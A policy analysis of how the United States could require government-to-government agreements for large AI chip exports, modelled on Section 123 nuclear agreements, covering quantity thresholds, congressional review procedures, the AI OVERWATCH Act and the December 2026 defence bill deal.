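The argument for tailoring agreements is that a partner that gets what it needs from Washington has less reason to build its own supply chain or turn to China. This is a good argument against a single uniform contract but a weaker one against fixed criteria, which set only a minimum. The UAE's nuclear agreement goes beyond the nine criteria of Section 123, and a chip agreement with Australia could likewise include permissions that one with Brazil did not. Egan's approach sets no such minimum. If negotiators may customize every term, the government with the most to offer in investment or military support can negotiate its way out of the security terms, and a later partner will ask for the same.

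Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, come closer to a list of criteria. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the day after the UAE deal, they suggested protections that "legal guarantees from the host government" should support:

- Companies that receive large numbers of chips cut ownership ties with China, Russia and other adversaries, and remove those countries' technology from their systems.
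- Large data centers that develop or run advanced models follow the National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems, and meet the security level that the US government requires of contractors handling unclassified data.
- Chinese customers may not use the chips remotely to train advanced models, or for military or intelligence work.
- Companies get US permission before they re-export chips or transfer them to someone else.
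- Companies report regularly on where the chips are and how they protect them, and cooperate with American investigations.

The fourth item is almost the same as criterion 5 of Section 123, which requires US consent to retransfers. The third is narrower than some members of Congress might like. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let Chinese companies keep renting foreign computing power for ordinary purposes, because renting keeps them dependent on foreign cloud services. They would enforce the list by threatening to withhold future licences. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer who broke the terms would soon need replacements, which the United States could refuse to license.

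They also suggest asking for things that have little to do with chips, such as an end to joint military exercises with China or support for American positions at the United Nations. The nuclear model is stricter here, since all nine of its criteria concern nuclear goods, nuclear activities or their products. Under a statute with a similar list, a president could still seek a vote at the United Nations but could not accept it in place of a security guarantee.

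*U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, written by Hussain (2026) for the New Lines Institute, proposes tying each chip shipment to the UAE's record. The two governments would agree on a list of authorized Emirati companies and make location trackers a formal part of their framework. The UAE would report on the status of the chips after each shipment. Washington would then set the size of future shipments based on how many chips the listed companies had bought and how often Washington suspected diversion to China.

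The scheme's gradual penalty is an advantage because American officials could cut the next shipment by a fifth without ending the relationship. Its weakness is that officials can count only the diversions they suspect, so a buyer who hides them well keeps a clean record, and the UAE itself provides the reports that are supposed to reveal them. Hussain also argues that the UAE's existing export controls would spare Washington the cost of ensuring compliance. That seems optimistic, since the same paper describes the UAE as a key transit point for chips smuggled to China.

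### CSET's standard agreement

In an October 2025 CSET report on the Gulf deals, Pablo Chavez made the proposal closest to fixed criteria. He proposed that the United States publish rules for deciding which countries get access to chips, based on a country's alignment with the United States, the intended use, the strength of its institutions, and the size of the deployment. Close allies would get access by default if they met basic safeguards, such as excluding Chinese hardware and attesting that the use is civilian. Countries with weak institutions would get less access, and the United States would do more of the checking itself.

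Three layers of rules would apply to each project. The first, an agreement between governments, would set the outer limits, including where the chips may go, what they may be used for and how much computing the country may host. The second would be a standard compliance programme for data centers, most obviously the data center branch of the Validated End-User scheme, under which an approved site can receive chips on consistent terms that include American audits and inspections. That scheme is voluntary, and as of October 2025 no company in the Gulf appeared to have joined it. The third layer, contracts between companies, would cover day-to-day details.

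CSET bases the contract layer on the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The agreement is a contract between the two companies, though the US and UAE governments helped negotiate it. It provides for a joint compliance committee, financial penalties, and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to sue G42 in an Emirati court. The text is unpublished, but it seems to cover only the computing that Microsoft operates in G42's buildings, not G42's other projects.

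The most useful passage for a drafter is a footnote in which Chavez assumes "a standardized baseline agreement" that the United States could use with many countries, adding particular provisions where needed. Section 123 works in much the same way, except that in Chavez's plan the executive branch writes the baseline and can rewrite it. Congress does not vote on the agreements under this plan. CSET would keep the process light because of competition from Huawei and Alibaba, which will not wait for American approvals. A standard text would save time compared with negotiating every clause afresh, but a period of congressional review would offset some of that saving.

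### Two designs from the executive branch

The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule tied the number of chips a country could import to its government's promises. According to Hussain, the rule put the UAE in a middle tier and capped its imports at 50,000 advanced chips unless it agreed to further security commitments.

The rule also gave companies ways around the country caps. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explain that a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027, and that each trusted American company could have placed up to 7 percent of its computing in any one country in a broad group. The limit for one approved foreign company was about six times the UAE's basic cap. That must have weakened a government's reason to sign an agreement, because its leading company could get far more chips by satisfying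 the Commerce Department directly. A statutory agreement would need to close this route, or the statute would apply mainly to countries whose companies had failed to win approval.

The text of the Diffusion Rule was public, but that was of limited help to governments that could not find out why they had been put in a particular tier. CSET reports that key partners could not tell whether Washington had excluded them for political reasons, for technical ones, or because of what they might do with the chips.

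The Trump administration then prepared its own draft rule, but the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March 2026 without publishing it. The draft had thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. At the highest threshold, according to press reports, the buyer's country might have had to offer security guarantees or invest in American data centers. This would have been the closest thing yet to a trigger for a government agreement. But the reported option to invest instead of offering guarantees is hard to reconcile with the nuclear model, in which money cannot replace a safeguard. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in 2025 that headline investment pledges often include projects already under way.

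| Proposal | Required by US law | Fixed criteria | Commitments by partner government | Review by Congress | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace" | No | General aims only | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | No. An international agreement | In part. A new agency would write them | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Egan, bilateral partnerships | No | No. Customized | Yes | No | Not specified |
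| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Gulf terms | No | In part. A recommended list | Yes | No | No. They expect many details to stay private |
| Hussain, shipments tied to record | No | No | Yes | Oversight, but no vote | Not specified |
| CSET, layered framework | No | In part. A standard baseline | Yes | No | In part. Public criteria for access |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No. A regulation | In part. Set by regulation | Optional, to raise a cap | No | In part. The rule was public |
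| Draft rule of March 2026 | No. A regulation | In part. Steps by number of chips | Reportedly, at the largest step | No | No. Never published |

Every entry in the table includes some commitment by the partner government, so that feature is hardly controversial. The disagreement with the nuclear model is about who may change the terms. The two regulations had the most precise numbers, and the executive branch dropped both without asking Congress.

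### How many chips should require an agreement

A statute for AI chips would need a quantity threshold because a single chip is harmless, whereas Section 123 can apply to a single reactor. Belfield gives no number for "large quantities", and CSET recommends thresholds without choosing them. The draft rule's steps are the best starting point, and converting them into electricity use shows what sort of building each one corresponds to.

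About 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips need 100 megawatts, or roughly 2.9 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. The third column below uses Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ratio for the GB200, an early Blackwell product with about 2.5 times the performance of an H100.

| Blackwell chips | Power | H100-equivalents | Share of a 5-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 megawatts | 2,500 | 0.06% |
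| 35,000 | 100 megawatts | 87,500 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 290 megawatts | 250,000 | 6% |
| 200,000 | 570 megawatts | 500,000 | 11% |
| 1.75 million | 5 gigawatts | 4.4 million | 100% |

A threshold of 1,000 chips is reasonable for requiring a licence but too low for requiring an agreement that goes to Congress. It would cover facilities as small as 3 megawatts, which universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies might run. If each of these needed an agreement, the State Department would have to negotiate with dozens of governments over projects that don't threaten anyone's lead in AI.

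The draft rule's top threshold of 200,000 chips may be too high. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They began to worry at around 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to put a Gulf company on track to build frontier-scale data centers. That is about 160,000 Blackwell chips, so a buyer could pass their warning level without reaching the top threshold. A threshold of 100,000 would leave some margin. However, they made these judgments a year and a half ago, assuming that the main concern was keeping the largest training projects in the United States.

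Neither of the larger steps would have covered the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy in November 2025, but G42's share was meant for a campus that could hold 1.75 million. If the law required an agreement only at the 200,000th chip, the United States would open negotiations when the campus was already running at 570 megawatts, before its first 1-gigawatt phase was full. The partner would already have most of the computing it urgently needed and could negotiate slowly. The United States would still control the replacement chips, but that would not matter for several years. A better rule would apply the threshold to a project's planned size, so that a campus designed for more than 100,000 chips needed an agreement before the first chip arrived.

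Estimates of how many chips a gigawatt can support vary widely. CSET reports that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi was expected to support around 100,000 GB300 chips, while the ratio above gives 350,000. Press estimates of 2.5 million chips for the whole campus imply 500,000 per gigawatt. CSET's figure may describe a first delivery rather than a full building, but the spread still makes megawatts a poor unit for a legal threshold. Power capacity is more useful for checking declared chip counts. Buyers can misreport the number of chips in a hall, but a power supply of several hundred megawatts is difficult to hide, and regulators would have reason to question a site that has built five times the power its declared chips need.

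### Split orders

If the law required an agreement for any order above 100,000 chips, a buyer could place five orders of 90,000 and receive 450,000 without one. The same thing can happen without any intent to evade the law. In what CSET calls "drift", an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, some cooling equipment, and another building. Each change looks minor, and American officials never review the whole.

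The law would therefore have to count all the chips in a country, not the chips in an order. Counting by company would leave a loophole, because a government could spread its purchases over several firms it controls. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see some benefit in spreading chips across companies. A state would find it awkward to seize several data centers and combine them for one training run, so the risk is lower than if a single company held all the chips. But a state could still do this, so they also want a limit on the total. A law could reflect this by applying once the national total reaches a set level, and by setting stricter terms where one company holds most of the chips.

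A running total creates a problem because chips wear out. A country that always operates 100,000 chips and replaces them every four years will have bought 300,000 by the eighth year. If the law counted purchases, that country would eventually need an agreement even though it was operating no more chips than before. Counting only working chips would be fairer, but owners would have to prove that they had destroyed their old chips or sold them to a permitted buyer. This would leave fewer used chips without a recorded owner, which are the ones smugglers want, but it would depend on a registry much like the one in Belfield's first phase.

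### American data centers abroad

American cloud companies own many of the largest data centers outside the United States, so a country's total depends heavily on whether their chips count toward it. Under the reported UAE deal for 500,000 chips a year, the country would pass 200,000 in about five months if all the chips count, but would take two years if only G42's fifth counts.

The case for exempting American companies is that Washington already has power over them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that if a US company is responsible for the chips, officials have less reason to fear diversion and more tools to deal with it. The Diffusion Rule used the same reasoning in letting trusted companies build up to a set share of their computing abroad. A company such as Microsoft would also object, with some reason, if its plans in one country were delayed because Congress disliked that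 country's government.

Even when an American company owns a data center abroad, the host government controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. CSET warns that the host's sovereignty over physical assets could eventually override American influence. Only the host government can promise not to seize the chips or interfere with their security, so that promise is needed whoever owns them. American ownership also gives Washington limited information about how the chips are used, because cloud companies can see only some of what their customers do.

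Ownership can be hard to establish. In the arrangement between Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company owns the building and Microsoft runs the cloud service inside it, while customers of either might develop the models. An exemption for "American data centers" would encourage buyers to find an American partner and put its name on the project. The July 2026 rule for the UAE leaves a similar term, "U.S. companies", undefined. If every chip in the country counted toward the threshold for requiring an agreement, regulators could apply the threshold without deciding who owns what. The agreement could then give American operators lighter reporting duties, where a mistake about ownership would do less damage.

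### New generations of chips

A threshold set as a fixed number of chips allows more computing power as chips improve. If a 2023 law had set the threshold at 200,000 chips, based on the H100, a buyer two years later could have installed 199,000 GB200 chips without an agreement. Those chips would have had the performance of almost 500,000 H100s.

The obvious fix is to measure total processing performance (TPP) instead, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does. A chip twice as fast would then use up twice as much of the allowance. A threshold for agreements could use the same unit, but it would have to be far higher than that rule's 12 million TPP.

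Even a threshold in TPP goes out of date, becoming too low in one respect and too high in another. The largest data centers keep growing, so a fixed threshold soon covers quite ordinary ones. In May 2025, xAI reportedly had about 200,000 H100s at its biggest site and planned to expand to as many as a million GB200s there, a 12-fold increase in performance. Meanwhile, developers learn to do more with the same chips. Egan reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a data center just under the threshold could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the law passed.

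Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the agreements. Congress should let it rise with the size of the largest American data centers if the aim is to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States, and lower it if the aim is to keep particular dangerous abilities from spreading. A falling threshold would soon become unworkable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that tens of thousands of chips are already enough for nuclear weapons modelling, and that El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs such simulations, uses 44,000. But they think restricting chips at that level is impractical, because so many people can rent this much computing over a network. Agreements between governments are better suited to keeping advanced development in the United States, and controls on end uses and customers are better suited to limiting the spread of dangerous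 abilities.

Congress could make the threshold rise over time by defining it as a percentage of the computing capacity of the largest American site. At 10 percent, the threshold would have been 20,000 H100-equivalents in May 2025 and would reach 250,000 once xAI completed its plan. Companies treat these capacity figures as trade secrets, so the Commerce Department would need the power to collect them and would have to publish the resulting threshold each year. Congress would also need to limit how far the department could raise the threshold in one step. Otherwise the department could set it just above the next large sale and remove the requirement for an agreement without a vote in Congress.

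## What review by Congress would add

American law already gives Congress two ways to review sensitive exports. Congress reviews each large arms sale, while for nuclear goods it reviews the agreement with the buyer's government, which comes before the sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the chip bill closest to becoming law, copies the arms-sale procedure and applies it only to sales to China and other countries of concern. The nuclear procedure would be a better model for a law on chip agreements with partner governments.

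### Reviewing one sale at a time

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days before for sales to NATO members and certain other allies. In that time, both chambers can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions in fifty years, and according to Khawam none has blocked a sale.

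That record makes the procedure look weaker than it is, because most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department first shows planned sales to the responsible committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days. Committee staff ask for classified briefings on the buyer and the reasons for the sale. If the chair or the senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally does not send the formal notice until it has dealt with the objection. An administration can therefore change or drop a sale before anyone introduces a resolution, and those cases do not appear among the 300. Because the process is confidential, it is hard to know how many there have been.

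A hold has no legal force, however. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The president can also skip the waiting period by certifying an emergency, as Trump did for Saudi Arabia in 2019. Members of both parties then threatened to abolish the emergency power, and Khawam thinks fear of such laws is one reason administrations usually respect holds.

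Reviewing chip sales one at a time would also make it hard for Congress to decide when to object. It would have seen the 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025 as a single case, but the Abu Dhabi campus could hold 1.75 million, or fifty orders of that size. Each notice would have described a buyer, a quantity and some licence conditions, and would have included a promise by the UAE government only if the department had chosen to ask for one.

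### Reviewing an agreement

Section 123 gives Congress 90 days to review an agreement, split into two periods. The president first sends the text and the State Department's unclassified assessment to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and consults them for at least 30 days. The president then submits the agreement to Congress with a formal approval and the classified annex, which starts a 60-day period. According to Kerr and Nikitin, presidents have in practice sent everything at the start, and the two periods have usually run back to back.

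The 90 days are days of "continuous session", which include weekends and most short breaks. The count pauses only when a chamber adjourns for more than three days under a resolution that both chambers have passed. If a Congress ends its final session before day 90, the count returns to zero. An agreement submitted to Congress on 1 November 2026 could not reach day 90 before the new Congress met in January, so it would have to wait until at least early April.

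At the start of the 60 days, each chamber automatically receives a joint resolution on the agreement. The committees must hold hearings and recommend a vote for or against it. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, the resolution goes to the floor anyway, under rules that limit debate. A chair who favours the agreement therefore cannot block the resolution by keeping it in committee, as chairs routinely do with ordinary bills.

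Since 2008 the president has also had to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of negotiations on new agreements. Members can therefore object while the text can still change, but the requirement does not let them stop the talks. It puts into law part of what arms-sale consultations achieve by custom.

The chip industry would face the 90-day wait once for each partner, not once for each shipment. If the United States and the UAE had had a finished text on 15 May 2025, the review would have ended in mid-August, three months before the Commerce Department issued its licences. They had no finished text, however, and negotiating one would have taken longer than the review. The Atomic Energy Act has a separate review procedure for agreements that transfer no nuclear material and cover only reactors of up to 5 megawatts. A chip law could have a similar procedure for countries that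 want a few medium-sized data centers.

### Why the default matters more than the wait

Suppose the president wants a chip agreement and many members of Congress do not. Under the ordinary nuclear procedure, the agreement takes effect after the waiting period unless a resolution of disapproval becomes law. The president would veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. If every member votes, the president can save the agreement with 146 supporters in the House or 34 in the Senate.

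Exempted agreements, which drop one or more of the nine criteria, by contrast take effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution of approval and it becomes law before the 60 days end. The veto doesn't help the president here, because the president wants the resolution to pass. That requires a majority in both chambers, so opponents can stop the agreement with a majority in either one.

| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | What opponents need if the president insists |
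|---|---|---|
| Arms sale | The sale can go ahead | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| Ordinary nuclear agreement | The agreement can take effect | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| Exempted nuclear agreement | The agreement cannot take effect | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |

The two defaults give different results whenever opponents have a majority in at least one chamber but lack two-thirds in the other. For example, 300 representatives and 60 senators might oppose an agreement. If it takes effect by default, Congress passes a resolution of disapproval and the president vetoes it. The House overrides the veto, but the Senate falls seven votes short, so the exports go ahead. If the agreement instead needs approval from Congress, the same opponents defeat it at the first vote.

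Lengthening the review from 30 days to 90 or 180 would not change the first result unless the extra time changed seven senators' minds. It might, because hearings can bring out facts and an administration may offer a side letter to win over doubtful senators. But a president with 34 firm votes in the Senate can sustain a veto however long the review lasts.

### What an exemption costs the president

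Requiring congressional approval for every chip agreement would give Congress the most control. But an agreement could then fail because Congress ran out of time or was caught up in an unrelated dispute, even if hardly any members objected to the terms. Other governments would have good reason to doubt that an agreement signed by the United States would take effect.

Under the nuclear law, the default depends on the agreement's terms. An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect unless Congress votes to block it, while one that omits a criterion needs a vote of approval. To omit one, the president must also determine that applying it would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize defence and security. The president therefore needs more support in Congress to make a concession. This helps American officials in negotiations, because they can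 tell the other side that leaving out a required clause would make approval harder and might cause the whole agreement to fail.

Kerr and Nikitin report that every Section 123 agreement in force is an ordinary one, and that Congress exempted cooperation with India through a separate law. Presidents have evidently preferred to meet the criteria, or to ask for special legislation, rather than use the exemption procedure. This is some evidence, though not proof, that the burden of seeking an exemption encourages presidents to meet the criteria, since partners who would never have accepted them may not have negotiated at all.

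Exemptions also address the objection that fixed criteria can become outdated. Khawam argues that a statutory ban on chip exports can persist through inertia after the reasons for it are gone, while a review procedure adapts to new circumstances. Khawam points out that the arms-sale law has lasted fifty years because it prescribes a process and not a result. Fixed criteria could outlast their reasons too, perhaps within a few chip generations. With an exemption procedure, a president could waive an outdated criterion for one partner without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law, as long as majorities in Congress agreed.

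A weakness of this arrangement is that the president decides whether an agreement needs an exemption. If the State Department concludes in its assessment that a vague clause satisfies a criterion, the agreement goes to Congress as an ordinary one, and members who disagree can block it only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Precise criteria are harder to interpret loosely. Members can easily check whether an agreement limits Chinese customers to a stated amount of computing, whereas almost any promise could pass as "adequate" security.

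### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The administration announced the same month that it would let China buy the H200. Mast expanded the bill in committee, and in June 2026 he offered a later version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June version sorts data center chips into two groups.

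"Covered" chips include every chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, as well as slower chips with high performance for their area or very fast connections to memory. The H200 is covered. Khawam notes that Nvidia's H20 probably falls below the processing limits but may still exceed the memory limit.

"Restricted" chips are the most powerful covered chips, with a performance of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Under the bill, a chip that first goes on sale after 1 January 2026 also counts as restricted if it meets the lower processing limits for covered chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below earlier export limits, and this clause would stop it from doing the same with a new product.

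The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell restricted chips to a country of concern, with no waiver for emergencies. It could still approve covered chips, after giving two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, at least 30 days' notice (60 if the notice arrives between 10 July and 7 September). The notice would include the application, the proposed licence, the quantity, the buyer and all the conditions. The department would also have to certify, among other things, that:

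- the conditions can be verified and enforced, and the government has no information that the buyer supports the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern;
- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips for American customers;
- the sale won't erode the American lead in total installed computing power.

The certifications may matter more than the vote. An official who signs one has to defend it later, and the department would have to attach the analysis it relied on. Under current rules, the department can approve H200 sales to China without showing Congress a certification or any supporting analysis.

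To stop a sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within 30 days of the notice. Because the Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it, both chambers would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days to leave time for an override. The original bill of December 2025 would have given these resolutions priority on the floor of both chambers, as in the arms-sale law. The June text omits that priority, so a committee could decline to act on a resolution, and 41 senators could block a vote by refusing to end debate. Priority would have made it much easier to get a recorded vote in the Senate, though overriding a veto there would still have taken 67 votes.

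The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April with Senator Elizabeth Warren and others, has no procedure for Congress to disapprove a licence. The department gives notice, waits 30 days, and may then issue the licence. Congress could still stop the sale by passing an ordinary law.

The review would also be largely hidden from the public. A resolution under the June text may disclose only the quantity and the buyer, so the two committees would see the licence conditions but the public would not. Congress had no say in the Gulf deals, and nobody could read their terms. The bill's procedure addresses the first problem for exports to adversaries but mostly leaves the second unsolved.

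### Partner countries in the bill

In the June text, the countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State can add other countries that were under a US arms embargo on 1 January 2026. Congress would review sales to buyers that are located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose parent company is, so a sale to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia would go to Congress but a sale to G42 or Humain would not. Even if the bill had been law since 2024, the Commerce Department could still have issued the November 2025 licences and waived G42's licence requirement in July 2026.

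The bill would loosen controls on exports to partner countries. It would exempt approved American companies, which it calls "trusted United States persons", from the main chip licence requirements when they send chips to any destination except Hong Kong, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The chips must stay under the company's ownership and control. To qualify, a company must meet standards for security and customer checks, submit to annual audits or attestations, and have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in countries of concern. It must also keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

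The last condition sets no limit for any single country, unlike the Diffusion Rule, which had a 7 percent cap. A company with a million chips of equal performance could put 500,000 of them in Abu Dhabi without a licence, unless the Commerce Department added a stricter limit in its regulations. The top step of the March 2026 draft rule is much lower, at 200,000 chips.

Khawam describes the aim as making it easier for partners to build on American technology, since complicated licensing might push them toward Chinese suppliers. But the exemption requires nothing of the host government, even though only the host can promise not to interfere with the chips. Congress could fix this by offering the exemption only in countries that have signed an agreement with the United States.

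The bill's definition of "allied country" excludes the UAE, but this would have little practical effect. The definition covers the countries that were in Country Group A of the export rules on 1 January 2026. The UAE joined that group in July 2026, and the department cannot bring it within the definition by reclassifying it. The definition applies only to a strategy paper that the administration must write and to a clause telling the department to "consider options" for extending the exemption to companies from some allied countries. Emirati companies would be ineligible for that extension, but American companies could still use the exemption in the UAE, and G42 would keep the separate approval it received in July.

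A law on chip agreements could usefully cover the countries outside group A:5 as of a stated date, because only Congress could then release a country from the law. Without the date, the Commerce Department could release a country by moving it into A:5.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Bills on chip exports rarely pass on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one part can block it only by vetoing the whole act. In 2025 sponsors tried to attach the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

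The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) published a coalition letter asking Congress to include the Act in the annual defence bill (NDAA) and to treat exports of advanced chips like foreign military sales. In July, Senator Jim Banks announced that the Senate's version would include it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the senator's office reposted, adds that the Senate package also contained two related bills, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

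The defence bill then stalled. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran and the growth in spending. In November a scandal at Nvidia strengthened the case for the chip bills. It involved a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, though Beijing denies that she is a spy. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China.

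Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. The leaders had not released the text by 4 December. Both chambers still have to vote on the defense bill, and the president has to sign it.

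| | House text, June 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Deal reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for countries of concern | Banned, no end date | Banned, no end date | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | 30 days' notice, Congress can block by joint resolution | 30 days' notice only | Congress has 30 days to block licences |
| Remote access by Chinese companies | No new control | No new control | Included |

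The shorter ban is the main concession. News reports describe the change as a cut from two years to 18 months, although the ban in the House text has no end date. The two years probably refer to the 24 months after the administration submits its strategy paper, during which the House text forbids the Commerce Department to change the technical limits. If the final version contains a true 18-month ban, the ban could expire in mid-2028, while President Trump is still in office.

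The 30-day window goes further than the Senate's April bill. Its value depends on whether the final text guarantees a floor vote. Even then, opponents of a sale would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The House committee's 42 to 2 vote suggests that such majorities might exist for blocking chips to China. The vote is weak evidence of similar support for blocking sales to Saudi Arabia or the UAE, which many of the same members regard as friends.

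Where the package deals with partner governments, it mainly puts pressure on them. The MATCH Act would give them 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Like a statutory agreement, the act would write demands on partner governments into law, but it would give them no text to negotiate and nothing specific in return.

### The constitutional dispute

David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority. The argument is that Article II of the Constitution makes the president responsible for foreign affairs. Chip exports have become part of diplomacy, as the Gulf deals show, and a president who must wait for Congress cannot offer or withdraw them freely.

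Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Congress has delegated its control over dual-use exports in four comprehensive laws since 1949, but it can attach conditions to that authority or take it back, as it has done before. The arms-export law prohibits sales of munitions to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president waives the ban. In the defence act for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter regime because it was worried about technology reaching China.

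This reply seems clearly stronger to me as a matter of law, and Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, reaches much the same view.

 

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president. A joint resolution meets this requirement because it goes to the president, which is also why opponents of a sale face a possible veto. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, but the Atomic Energy Act still relies on one in a related procedure, for nuclear exports that the president authorizes against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings. Kerr and Nikitin warn that using it could invite a legal challenge.

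Senator Banks has a political answer to the charge that the bill usurps the president's role. He presents the bill as putting President Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This is fair for Blackwell-class chips, which the administration does not let China buy, but not for the H200. Banks's April bill would cancel every existing licence for covered chips to countries of concern, including any that the department had granted under its January 2026 policy.

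Unlike the AI OVERWATCH Act, a law on chip agreements would concern negotiations with foreign governments, where the president's claim to authority is strongest. Section 123 avoids this problem by making exports depend on an agreement but leaving the president to decide whether to seek one. A chip law in the same form would regulate commerce, whereas a law requiring the president to open talks with Saudi Arabia by a fixed date would be much easier to challenge.

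## Nuclear criteria that carry over to chips

Three of the nine nuclear criteria would work for chips with modest changes: the US right to demand the goods back (criterion 4), US consent before the partner transfers them to anyone else (criterion 5), and physical security (criterion 6). Congress wrote all three for objects kept in a known building, as AI chips are. The criteria fit less well for the computing that chips do and the models stored beside them, because both can leave the building over a network.

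To see how each clause would work, suppose a partner government's state company owns a 100-megawatt data center with 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. G42 and Humain were each allowed to buy about that many in November 2025, at a cost of roughly $1 billion. The state company uses some of the chips and rents out the rest.

### Moving the chips

American export rules already come close to criterion 5 when chips physically move. The state company may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security to ship 2,000 chips to a subsidiary abroad (a re-export) or to sell them to a private company in the same country (an in-country transfer).

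An agreement would make the partner government responsible as well. At present the duty falls on the state company, and the Bureau can do little to a foreign company beyond fining it or cutting off its supply. The partner government has customs officers who can stop a shipment and police who can search a warehouse. A clause could bar any chip from leaving its registered building without US consent, and require the partner to criminalize unauthorized removal and report missing chips within a few days. Faulty chips regularly go back to the manufacturer for repair, so the agreement should include advance consent for those trips.

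A drafter could start from a certification in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. According to JD Supra, some buyers had to promise not to transfer chips outside a list of 18 places, most of them close US allies, and the promise covered cloud access as well as shipment. If the chips in a shipment exceeded a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, the Bureau had to receive the certification before the first export. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a Blackwell chip with 2.5 times its performance has about 40,000. About 6,400 of these Blackwell chips would have reached the threshold, which is less than a fifth of the state company's order.

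### Renting the chips out

Criterion 5, copied word for word, would not cover the easiest way to pass on the benefit of a chip, which is to rent it out over a network. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 of the 35,000 chips this way, and an inspector would still find every chip in its rack. Nuclear negotiators never had to deal with this because nobody can make plutonium in someone else's reactor remotely.

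The Bureau's November 2026 rule limits such rentals to 12 million TPP unless the data center has a licence. That is about 300 Blackwell chips, or less than 1 percent of the state company's. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked" data centers, which share workloads over a network as if they were one site. The company therefore could not stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. A data center that already served Chinese customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

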